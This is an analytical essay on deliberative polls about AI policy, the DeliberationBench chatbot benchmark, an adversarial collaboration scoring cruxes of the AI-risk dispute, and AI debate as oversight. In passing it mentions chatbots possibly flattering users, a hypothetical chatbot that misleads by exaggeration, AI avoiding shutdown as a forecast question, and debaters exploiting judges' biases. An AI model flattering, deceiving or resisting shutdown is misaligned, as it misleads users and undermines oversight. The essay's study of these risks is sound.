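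The tribe problem listed every explanation, so it is a weaker test of whether the method helps analysts think of them. Heuer's example is India's 1998 nuclear tests, which surprised American intelligence agencies that had seen no indication India would test soon. Heuer argues that his method would have made analysts consider whether India was hiding its preparations and, if so, whether they could expect to see any evidence. This is plausible but easy to say in hindsight. The little experimental evidence available isn't encouraging. Dhami and colleagues cite work with 27 junior engineers in which grid users didn't consistently think of more explanations than people using two other techniques.

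An overseer can ask an AI system for a list of explanations without using a count of pluses and minuses to choose among them. If the system attributes a fall in deaths to a sepsis alarm, the hospital's medical director could ask what else might explain the fall, such as milder illness among patients. She could then ask how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation, and how likely each explanation was before anyone looked at the evidence.

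## Deliberative polls on AI policy

Researchers could score the analysts on the tribe problem because it had a right answer, but many questions about AI don't have one. Whether a bank should have to let customers appeal an AI system's decision, for example, depends partly on how much people value a hearing and how much delay and expense they will accept to get one. An ordinary poll can count opinions on this, but many respondents will never have thought about it. In the 1980s the political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what a cross-section of the public would think after considering a question properly.

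Organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to take part. Those who accept receive a briefing and then meet, traditionally for a weekend. They discuss the proposals with a moderator in randomly assigned small groups, and between discussions they question a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the interview questions again. Many polls also have a control group, which answers the questions both times but doesn't deliberate.

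The polls on AI have mostly used a video platform built at Stanford. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes how the platform's software replaces the moderator. The software gives each speaker 45 seconds, prompts quiet members to speak, and asks each group of about ten to vote on whether it has covered the arguments.

### A map one level deep

The briefing lists proposals, with arguments for and against each. Organisers ask outside advisers, ideally from rival camps, to check it for accuracy and balance. An entry on appeals might look like this (the arguments are invented):

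- Proposal: People should be able to appeal an AI decision to a human.
  - For: A person may notice circumstances that the system ignored.
  - Against: Reviews cost money, and companies will pass on the cost.
  - Against: Reviewers will mostly agree with the software.

This is an issue-based record, like those in the Italian party experiment, but it stops after one level, with no replies to the arguments, and it doesn't mark the cruxes. The last argument is a causal claim that researchers could test, while the second also raises a value question about how much an appeal is worth. Participants have to work this out for themselves in discussion.

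Organisers quiz participants on facts and ask their opinions of the proposals. The quiz questions are usually less relevant to the decision than they could be. At a poll in New Haven, Connecticut, on airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, organisers asked participants how many people lived in the region and whether job growth had beaten the national average. Someone could learn both facts and still have no reason to change their mind about the airport. In a poll on AI policy, a quiz on the facts that people's opinions depend on, such as how often human reviewers overturn an AI decision, would show more about whether those opinions had become better founded.

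### Colorado, AI agents and Norwegian parole

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the law lets people correct wrong personal data used in a decision and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the law's proposals. The lab, which Fishkin directs, brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively.

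The lab's description of the poll does not report knowledge gains or opinion shifts. Based on the sample sizes, a simple comparison with the control group had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the national sample. In the Colorado sample, a shift would have to be twice as large to have the same chance of being detected, so a finding of "no change" there would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

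A month later the lab worked with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere to run an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

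Neither account reports figures for these opinions, a control group or quiz scores. Most of the findings describe what people thought, not how their opinions changed, so people may have already wanted to approve an agent's purchases before they read the briefing. The lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies. Reporting participants' opinions before and after that forum, alongside a control group's, would show whether it changed them.

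In a Norwegian experiment, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*) asked citizens to deliberate on three uses of AI by the state: deciding where refugees should live, helping people on welfare into work, and parole. They surveyed participants and a control group before and after. Participants learned more about the three uses and became more supportive of them overall. According to the project's website, NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, people also expressed significant concerns, which varied by party and social background.

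Arnesen and colleagues present this as experimental support for earlier surveys in which people who knew more about AI liked it more. But the control group only helps to show the effect of the whole event. Participants also met experts, heard their neighbours' opinions and spent hours thinking about AI, any of which might have raised support. Testing the effect of knowledge would require giving some people the facts without the rest of the event. Greater support also doesn't show that the systems work. Governments can run a trial to find out whether an algorithm's placements make refugees more likely to find jobs.

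Meta held an earlier forum with the lab in 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave. CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, with a control group in each country. Here too, participants became more positive about AI, especially those who had known little about it, and the attitudes of people who used AI moved closer to those of people who didn't.

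### Taking the weekend apart

The briefing, the discussion and the experts could each cause such changes. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, separated some of these causes in the 2002 New Haven poll. They interviewed 1,032 people, 133 of whom came for the weekend. Everyone received a briefing on two issues, the airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. On Saturday morning, half of the 16 small groups discussed the airport and the other half discussed tax sharing. All of them then answered the questions again before switching issues.

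At that point the two halves differed only in what they had discussed that morning, so any difference between them beyond chance is due to the discussion and the session with experts. These are the changes since the first interview, with opinions on scales from −1 to 1 and quiz gains in percentage points.

| | Discussed tax sharing first | Discussed the airport first |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift from local control of taxes towards non-compulsory sharing | 0.313 | −0.012 |
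| Gain on tax-sharing quiz questions | 40 | 6 |
| Opinion shift towards ending airport service | 0.085 | 0.168 |
| Gain on airport quiz questions | 9 | 16 |

On tax sharing, the briefing alone barely changed opinions, but the morning's session changed them a lot. On the airport, both halves moved somewhat, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues think this is because people already knew about the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on its expansion in the previous year, compared with seven on tax sharing. If they are right, polls on unfamiliar questions about AI should produce large shifts, and the shifts should shrink as the questions become familiar.

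Farrar and colleagues also tested whether people came to see the options in the same way, even if they preferred different ones. The tax options can be arranged in a line, from no sharing to compulsory sharing. People fit the line if they like options less the further they are from their favourite, so someone who likes both extremes and dislikes the middle doesn't fit. If everybody fits one line, majority votes between pairs of options can't go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

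Over the weekend, the largest share of people whose rankings fitted a single arrangement of the options along a line rose from 52% to 80% on tax sharing, but only from 77% to 81% on the airport. By the halfway point, the tax-sharing figure had risen by 21 percentage points among people who had already discussed that topic and by 7 among the others. This suggests that discussion can give people a shared picture of what a dispute is about without making them agree on the answer.

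The New Haven design can't separate the effect of the small groups from that of the experts, since each session included both. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* also cites a 2022 experiment by Sandefur and colleagues that tests parts of the method separately. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test of whether people need to talk at all. In 2017, the researchers recruited constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform. One group of 198 people discussed it in an online text chat. Another 102 went through the same videos, arguments and trade-offs alone, on screens that made it hard to skip ahead. A control group of 102 had access to the same material but could easily skip it.

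People who worked alone scored 7 percentage points higher than the control group on a six-question quiz, and people who talked scored 4 points higher. This difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant, so people who worked alone learned at least about as much as those who talked, as far as such a short quiz can show. But people who talked were more satisfied with the session, more enthusiastic about the issue and more likely to believe they had changed their minds.

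These are good reasons for a senator to hold discussions, but they aren't evidence of better judgment. The comparison is also less reliable because people in the chat had to appear at a fixed time, and 32 of them left without finishing the survey. Minozzi and colleagues therefore had to weight the groups to make them comparable.

The quiz result is encouraging for overseers, who usually work alone. If it holds up, a hospital director could learn the facts about a sepsis alarm without organising a discussion, by using a guide that makes her consider each objection before moving on.

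### Reasons, anecdotes and group pressure

Critics of group discussion worry that people change their minds to fit in. Members may drift towards a common opinion, follow the most confident speakers, or become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this shift towards extremes in groups of like-minded people. Deliberative polls try to avoid it by assigning people to groups at random, so that most groups contain some disagreement.

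Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for signs of real reconsideration in the data from the 2023 chatbot forum and a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual worlds. If everyone simply drifts towards the middle, the person who liked a proposal more than her neighbour did will still like it more afterwards. If people respond to arguments individually, some of these orderings should reverse. Goyal and colleagues call this opinion mixing. They measure it with a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of participants:

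τ = share of pairs in the same order before and after − share of pairs that swapped

Lower values of τ mean more mixing. Deliberation lowered τ compared with the control group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. The effect was consistent but small. In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 for deliberators and 0.296 for the control group, which means that 37.6% of pairs swapped among deliberators and 35.2% among people who only answered the same survey twice. In 2023, the figures were 33.7% and 30.8%.

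So most of the reordering happens without deliberation, probably because people don't have settled opinions on such questions. The small amount that deliberation adds may not come from good reasoning, since τ would also fall if some participants left confused and answered more randomly.

To find out what changes people's opinions, Goyal and colleagues analysed a third event, a 2021 poll involving 38 American colleges and universities. They had language models rate 6,232 statements from 116 groups for support of the proposal, novelty, and how well the speaker justified the point. Groups that voiced more support moved further towards the proposal, by an average of 1.6 points on the 0-to-10 opinion scale for each extra point of support (on a scale from 0 to 2). The figure was about 2.1 points in groups whose statements scored one point higher for justification on a five-point scale. Novelty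 made no clear difference.

This finding would fit a group persuaded by the best stories about as well as one persuaded by the best arguments, because the justification score depended on whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point." A moving story about one person denied a loan by an algorithm would score well, even if the case was very unusual, while careful reasoning from national statistics might score worse.

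Nobody assigned groups to hear better-justified statements, so other differences between groups could explain the pattern. In particular, speakers may have voiced changes of mind that had already happened. Goyal and colleagues partly address this problem by looking at people who said nothing about a proposal, 28% of a group on average. These people's views also moved in the direction of the support they heard, and the link was again stronger where the statements were better justified. That makes it more likely that the discussion influenced them, but silent people might be especially prone to going along with the group.

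A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of reasons from the effect of group pressure. Researchers could show some people only the arguments made in a group and others only how many members supported the proposal. If the count changed people's opinions as much as the arguments did, the critics would have a strong case.

### Who writes the briefing

Everyone in the New Haven poll read the same briefing. This makes the comparison between groups fair, but the poll cannot show whether a different briefing would have led to different opinions. This limit matters most when the sponsor has an interest in the result, as six technology companies do in the rules for AI agents. The lab asked academics and nonprofits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology to vet the forum's briefing, and some of them also served on the expert panels.

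Vetting by rivals is good at catching misleading claims, since one side usually has a reason to object. It is less useful for finding arguments that neither side wants to raise. For example, companies and privacy groups might argue at length about how an agent should ask for approval and never mention that people may stop reading the requests after the first week. Participants can raise this themselves, but only if one of them thinks of it.

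Organisers could measure how much a poll's result depends on who writes the briefing. They would ask two separate committees, each balanced, to write a briefing on the same proposals, then give each briefing to half of the participants and compare the two halves' opinions. If the opinions were similar, the choice of writers would be much less of a concern.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that the 962 participants in a 2021 poll on climate and energy significantly changed their opinions on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards more action. Supporters of the method could argue that people learned about the problem and responded sensibly, while opponents could argue that the briefing pushed them. It would be useful to know which explanation is right, because the opinion shifts are consistent with both.

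Defenders of deliberative polls reply that policy opinions have no right answers, so a fair procedure is the best standard available. This is convincing for value cruxes. A deliberative poll would be a sensible way to ask a hospital's patients how many false alarms they would accept for each life saved, but a poor way to find out how many lives the alarm saves, however fair the discussion. Most policy proposals involve both kinds of question, and a single rating from 0 to 10 doesn't show which one a participant changed her mind about.

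### Chatbots scored against citizens

Despite these doubts, researchers have begun to use deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI systems. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) judges whether a chatbot influences people's political opinions for better or worse by testing whether it moves them in the same direction as a deliberative poll does. This comparison avoids having to settle which political opinions are right.

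The experiment used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes and benefits, climate, voting and AI chatbots. Each of the 4,088 American participants was randomly assigned one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

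About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the original polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This link was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals and the others, but not among people who had talked about travel. The travel group was a third of the size, so its averages were noisier, and a direct test of the difference between the two links would be more convincing than this contrast. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated some as much more enjoyable and accurate than others.

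The chatbot conversations reproduced only some of the polls' effects. In the polls, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved 0.31 points closer together on the 0-to-10 scale, but after the conversations the gap was practically unchanged. Opinions as a whole became less spread out in the polls but slightly more spread out after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a stranger from the other party to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

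### Should the polls be the standard?

Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explains the reasoning behind the benchmark, which is that we should be reassured if AI conversations change people's views in much the same way as a deliberative poll does. Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons to trust the polls: people with different politics can accept the procedure, participants learn facts, and they change their minds for reasons they recognise as their own.

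A chatbot can match the poll's result without any of these virtues. Suppose a poll raises average support for a wealth tax from 5.0 to 5.8. One chatbot explains the tax fairly, and support among its users rises to 5.8. A second exaggerates how much money the tax would raise, and support also rises to 5.8. A third points out a mistake in the poll's briefing, and support falls to 4.7. The proposed benchmark would give the honest and dishonest chatbots the same score and rank the one that corrected the mistake last.

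The match could also arise because briefings and language models both draw on what experts and journalists have written, and so probably present many of the same arguments. People who hear the same arguments will often change their views in the same direction, whether or not the arguments are good. A model that had learned the same errors that appear in the briefing would score well partly because of them.

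Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that a similar shift doesn't imply a similar mechanism, that a model might sometimes be a better influence than a poll, and that developers shouldn't train models to match the benchmark. They also warn that old polls go out of date, and they left out immigration for that reason. Polls on AI policy may go out of date even faster. Government Technology reports that Colorado's legislature delayed enforcement of its AI law until June 2026 and that a state working group has drafted a new framework, so opinions on the original proposals may soon be of little use as a standard.

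They recommend investigating individual proposals on which a model and a poll push people in opposite directions, especially if the model's maker would profit from the difference. This is a sensible use of the benchmark, because an investigator can read the conversations and check the facts. It can flag some kinds of bad influence, but a model that isn't flagged may still be misleading people. The models in the experiment were also behaving normally. Hewitt and colleagues note that models shift opinions more when researchers tell them to persuade, and an overseer would worry most about a model that was trying to persuade people.

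The benchmark would be much more informative if each proposal came with a short quiz on its factual cruxes, because researchers could then see whether people who changed their minds had learned something true. Users of the second chatbot, for example, would overestimate how much a wealth tax would raise. Hewitt and colleagues asked people how accurate the chatbot seemed, which is a poor guide to whether it was accurate. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) did measure political knowledge, and found that conversations with AI raised it as effectively as searching the internet.

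## A search for the cruxes of the AI-risk dispute

Double crux is an exercise for two people who already disagree, whereas people often come to a deliberative poll without a settled opinion. It was developed by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Each person looks for their own cruxes, and the two compare them until they find a claim that would change one person's mind if true and the other's if false.

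Suppose a doctor wants the hospital to buy a sepsis alarm and the head nurse doesn't. Eventually the doctor admits that the alarm would be pointless if night staff ignored it, and the nurse admits that she would want it if she thought they would answer it. They can now stop arguing and try the alarm on one ward for a month to see whether night staff answer it. If a trial is impossible, they can check something easier, such as how often night staff answer the alarms they already have.

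In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien labels the double crux exercise "preliminary/tentative". A reader of the separate *Double Crux* essay on the forum LessWrong suggested that the crux may not matter much, and that the exercise might work mainly because it gets people to think about the issue instead of trying to win. Testing this would require a comparison group that talks for just as long without looking for cruxes.

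The subtitle of *Double Crux* is now "A Strategy for Mutual Understanding", but the essay's web address suggests it was once "a strategy for resolving disagreement". These goals differ because two people can understand each other well and still disagree, or agree without understanding each other, perhaps because one is tired of arguing. A search for the cruxes of the dispute over AI risk made much more progress toward understanding than toward agreement.

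### Eleven people on each side

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) was 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for worrying.

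*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up to the tournament, run in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the probability of extinction below 1% and explained their reasons well. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put it above 10%, from among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

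Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then proposed cruxes. The sceptics also had a reading list and could question AI-risk experts in three seminars.

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they estimated how likely an event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, caused by AI and beginning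 before 2100.

By the end, the median forecast of a catastrophe had fallen from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and they would have read the same news without joining the project.

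### How to score a crux

A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. In this invented example, two sides forecast whether a disaster will happen and how a crux that bears on it will resolve.

| | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that the crux is true | 50% | 10% | |
| Chance of the disaster if the crux is true | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
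| Chance of the disaster if the crux is false | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

The simplest score is the expected size of the change in a side's forecast:

score = (chance the crux is true × change if true) + (chance it is false × change if false)

The expected size of the change is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points for the concerned side and 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 points for the sceptics. The calculation ignores the direction of each change because the rises and falls would otherwise cancel out. They cancel because someone who expected, on balance, to be more worried after hearing the answer should already be more worried.

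Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version, since they consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If a forecast moves from *q* to *p*, they measure the change as

*p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

They average this over the two answers, as above, and compare the result with the score of a perfect crux, which would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The invented crux scores about 6% of a perfect one for the concerned side and 11% for the sceptics, even though the sceptics expect to change their estimate by less than a point.

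Settling a crux can also widen a disagreement. If the invented crux turns out to be true, both sides become more worried, but the concerned side's forecast rises more, and the gap grows from 19 points to 24.5. If it is false, the gap shrinks to 9.5. Whether the gap grows also depends on how it is measured, because a true crux reduces the ratio of the concerned side's forecast to the sceptics' from 20 to about 5.5.

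Calculating the expected gap requires one probability for the crux, but the two sides disagree about that too, so the researchers take the geometric mean of their odds. Here the odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, which gives 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 24.5 + 0.75 × 9.5, or about 13 points.

That apparent progress comes from each side expecting the *other* to move. The concerned side expects the sceptics to end up at 3% on average, and the sceptics expect the concerned side to end up at 12%. These expectations rest on different odds for the same crux, so at least one side has misjudged it.

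### The cruxes that scored highest

This table shows some of the study's questions, all with a 2030 deadline. The scores are percentages of a perfect crux, and all figures are medians.

| Question | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Score, concerned | Score, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
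| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction will very probably exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
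| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each side's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That is an odd crux, because it shows whose judgment they trust but not what would persuade them. If the safety researchers became half as worried, the concerned group's median forecast would drop to 6%, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change.

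Some much-discussed topics scored zero. Many participants didn't connect faster economic growth with AI risk, or didn't find 4% growth surprising. Another example is in *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's collection of the study's data and code. A participant with the pseudonym Eve thought there was a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in the costliest cyberattacks and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve's forecast of catastrophe was 3% whether or not this happened, so the question wasn't a crux for Eve.

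The METR question did the most to narrow the gap between the two sides. When the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, one of two versions of this question was the best available for 49 of the 121 pairs. In one pair, Yael, who was concerned, started at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Combining their odds gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, so their expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a fall of 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap, apparently because they calculated the percentage on the logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points.

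One of the best cruxes that 22 people found in eight weeks would remove about a twentieth of a typical disagreement. Several cruxes together might remove more, but the researchers didn't ask for forecasts on combinations. The sceptics' low starting probabilities also limit how much any question can be expected to narrow the disagreement, because someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%.

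The answers were also unreliable. One question asked about AI causing two disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median forecast was that, if this happened, the chance of catastrophe would be 37%. When they spent about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast. This change suggests that small differences between the scores mean little. Resampling the participants also showed that chance could explain much of the ranking.

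### Events, timing and outlook

Most of the dispute evidently isn't about what will happen by 2030. The two sides also agreed about some much later developments. The median forecast on each side was about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100.

The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of jobs that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and long delays between inventing a technology and using it widely. They also doubted that an AI system would acquire goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, while the concerned group thought many goals would give it such a reason.

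The gap shrinks if the question covers a thousand years and includes other very bad outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. The median estimates were then 40% for the concerned side and 30% for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result. Part of the dispute is therefore about timing. The concerned side puts most of the danger before 2100, and the sceptics spread it over centuries. But a broader question is also easier to agree on. When the researchers asked only whether AI would kill more than 60% of people before 2100, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

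Rosenberg and colleagues found that a difference in general outlook lay behind these forecasts. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned side thought past technologies were a poor guide to AI and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species.

Each side also thought the other had the burden of proof backwards. Sceptics said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five safeguards, each with an independent 30% chance of failing. If a catastrophe requires all five to fail, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If one failure is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Two people could agree on every probability in a map and still reach these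 opposite conclusions because they disagree about how the boxes connect.

An argument map can show that difference, just as it can distinguish premises that support a conclusion only together from premises that support it separately, but a list of forecasting questions can't. The project's scores may therefore have missed a crux that its participants described clearly in conversation.

The study also provides little evidence about values, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked for forecasts, which could reveal a moral disagreement only indirectly. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The gap in forecasts that the project tried to close might also matter less than one would expect, at least for policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity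 calls for the same response as a 25% chance. For someone with that view, the gap isn't a crux for what governments should do.

### Agreement and understanding

If the purpose of looking for cruxes is to bring people together, the project failed. The two sides were about five points closer after eight weeks, and some of that change was due to news. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the later journal article, refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration in its subtitle, while the original report's subtitle referred to "potential and pitfalls".

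Aumann's agreement theorem, which Sabien lists among the ideas behind double crux, gives a theoretical reason to expect more. It shows that two perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities must agree once their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. But these participants didn't start with the same probabilities. The researchers had chosen them because they disagreed, and they had different views of how the world usually works. Eight weeks of discussion also gave them few new facts about AI.

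Convergence isn't a good measure of judgment. If the true risk is close to 25%, a concerned participant who moves towards the sceptics' estimate becomes less accurate. An overseer with two expert advisers shouldn't be reassured just because their estimates have converged.

The project arguably succeeded, because it showed where the dispute lies and gave people good reason to stop expecting next year's growth figures to settle it. Scholars who have taken part in other adversarial collaborations describe similar benefits. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted and 24% that they hadn't, while 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of these said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

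Rosenberg and colleagues' main evidence that the two sides understood each other is a survey in which each side listed the other's best arguments. The lists matched fairly well, but a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed an important omission. The sceptics' summary left out the concerned side's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics seem to have understood the separate claims better than how the concerned side combined them.

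A stricter test would mix each side's real arguments with the opponents' summaries of them and ask people on that side to pick out the real ones. If they couldn't, that would be good evidence that the opponents understood the arguments. But without a comparison group, the test couldn't show that the search for cruxes produced that understanding. On the present evidence, the project was useful for describing the dispute, but we don't know whether structuring the dispute made anyone's forecast more accurate.

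### What has come due

Some of these forecasts can be checked over time, and there is an early answer to the question of whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found by working with Anthropic's Claude.

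The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) also covers the checks. OpenAI had already released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September. A panel at Open Philanthropy will make the official ruling on the question, but it's hard to see how the panel could say no.

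The sceptics' forecast was better here, at 20% compared with the concerned side's 10%. They also thought it slightly more likely that AI would reliably write long programs without bugs by 2030 (70% compared with 65%). So people who are less worried about AI don't necessarily expect it to be less capable.

Overall, however, forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of only 9.7% to advances on AI tests that did happen.

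This weakens one argument for siding with the sceptics. Another reader of the institute's summary argued that a complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it can't persuade people with excellent forecasting records. But those records come mostly from questions that closed within a couple of years, and the same people have forecast AI progress badly. The experts' forecasts about the Olympiad were closer, but they also expected slower progress than occurred. Neither side's errors about mathematics show that it is wrong about extinction.

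These results also don't show how likely forecasters now think a catastrophe is. The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, described in *Introducing LEAP*, but that announcement came before the panel's surveys on risk. Asking the original 22 people again would be more informative, because they said in 2023 how they would react if AI solved one of the famous problems. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, so the news should barely have changed their forecasts.

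Those predictions may be unreliable. Concerned participants said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, yet within weeks three of them had lowered their forecasts because of the political reaction to GPT-4. If the mathematics has moved people more than they expected, the other scores may also be too low, including the METR question's 5%. That question will take longer to test, because most of the agreement it was expected to produce depends on METR and similar groups finding nothing, which nobody can confirm until the end of 2030.

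## AI debates judged by people

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who usually knows less than either system decides which answer is right. The systems are assigned their answers, whereas the forecasters in the AI-risk project argued for their own opinions. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

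Suppose an AI system tells the hospital's medical director that the sepsis alarm catches 60% of cases. She would have trouble finding a flaw in that claim by herself. A second system, arguing against the alarm, could point out that the figure leaves out many patients who fell ill in their first hour. She could then check this in the study, which she would not have thought to do otherwise.

The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. A debater with the false answer has to keep its story consistent with everything the judge can check, while its opponent only needs to find one contradiction. If lies are harder to defend, honest debaters will usually win, and developers can train AI systems to be honest by rewarding them for winning.

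Debate could fail if a false argument is so long that nobody can find the flaw in it. It could also fail if a debater trained to win learns to exploit the judge's confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues call such biases an important source of uncertainty about whether true arguments will have the advantage that debate requires.

### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%, the same as guessing between two answers. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that consultancy is artificially weak if the consultant has to defend an answer it would never have chosen.

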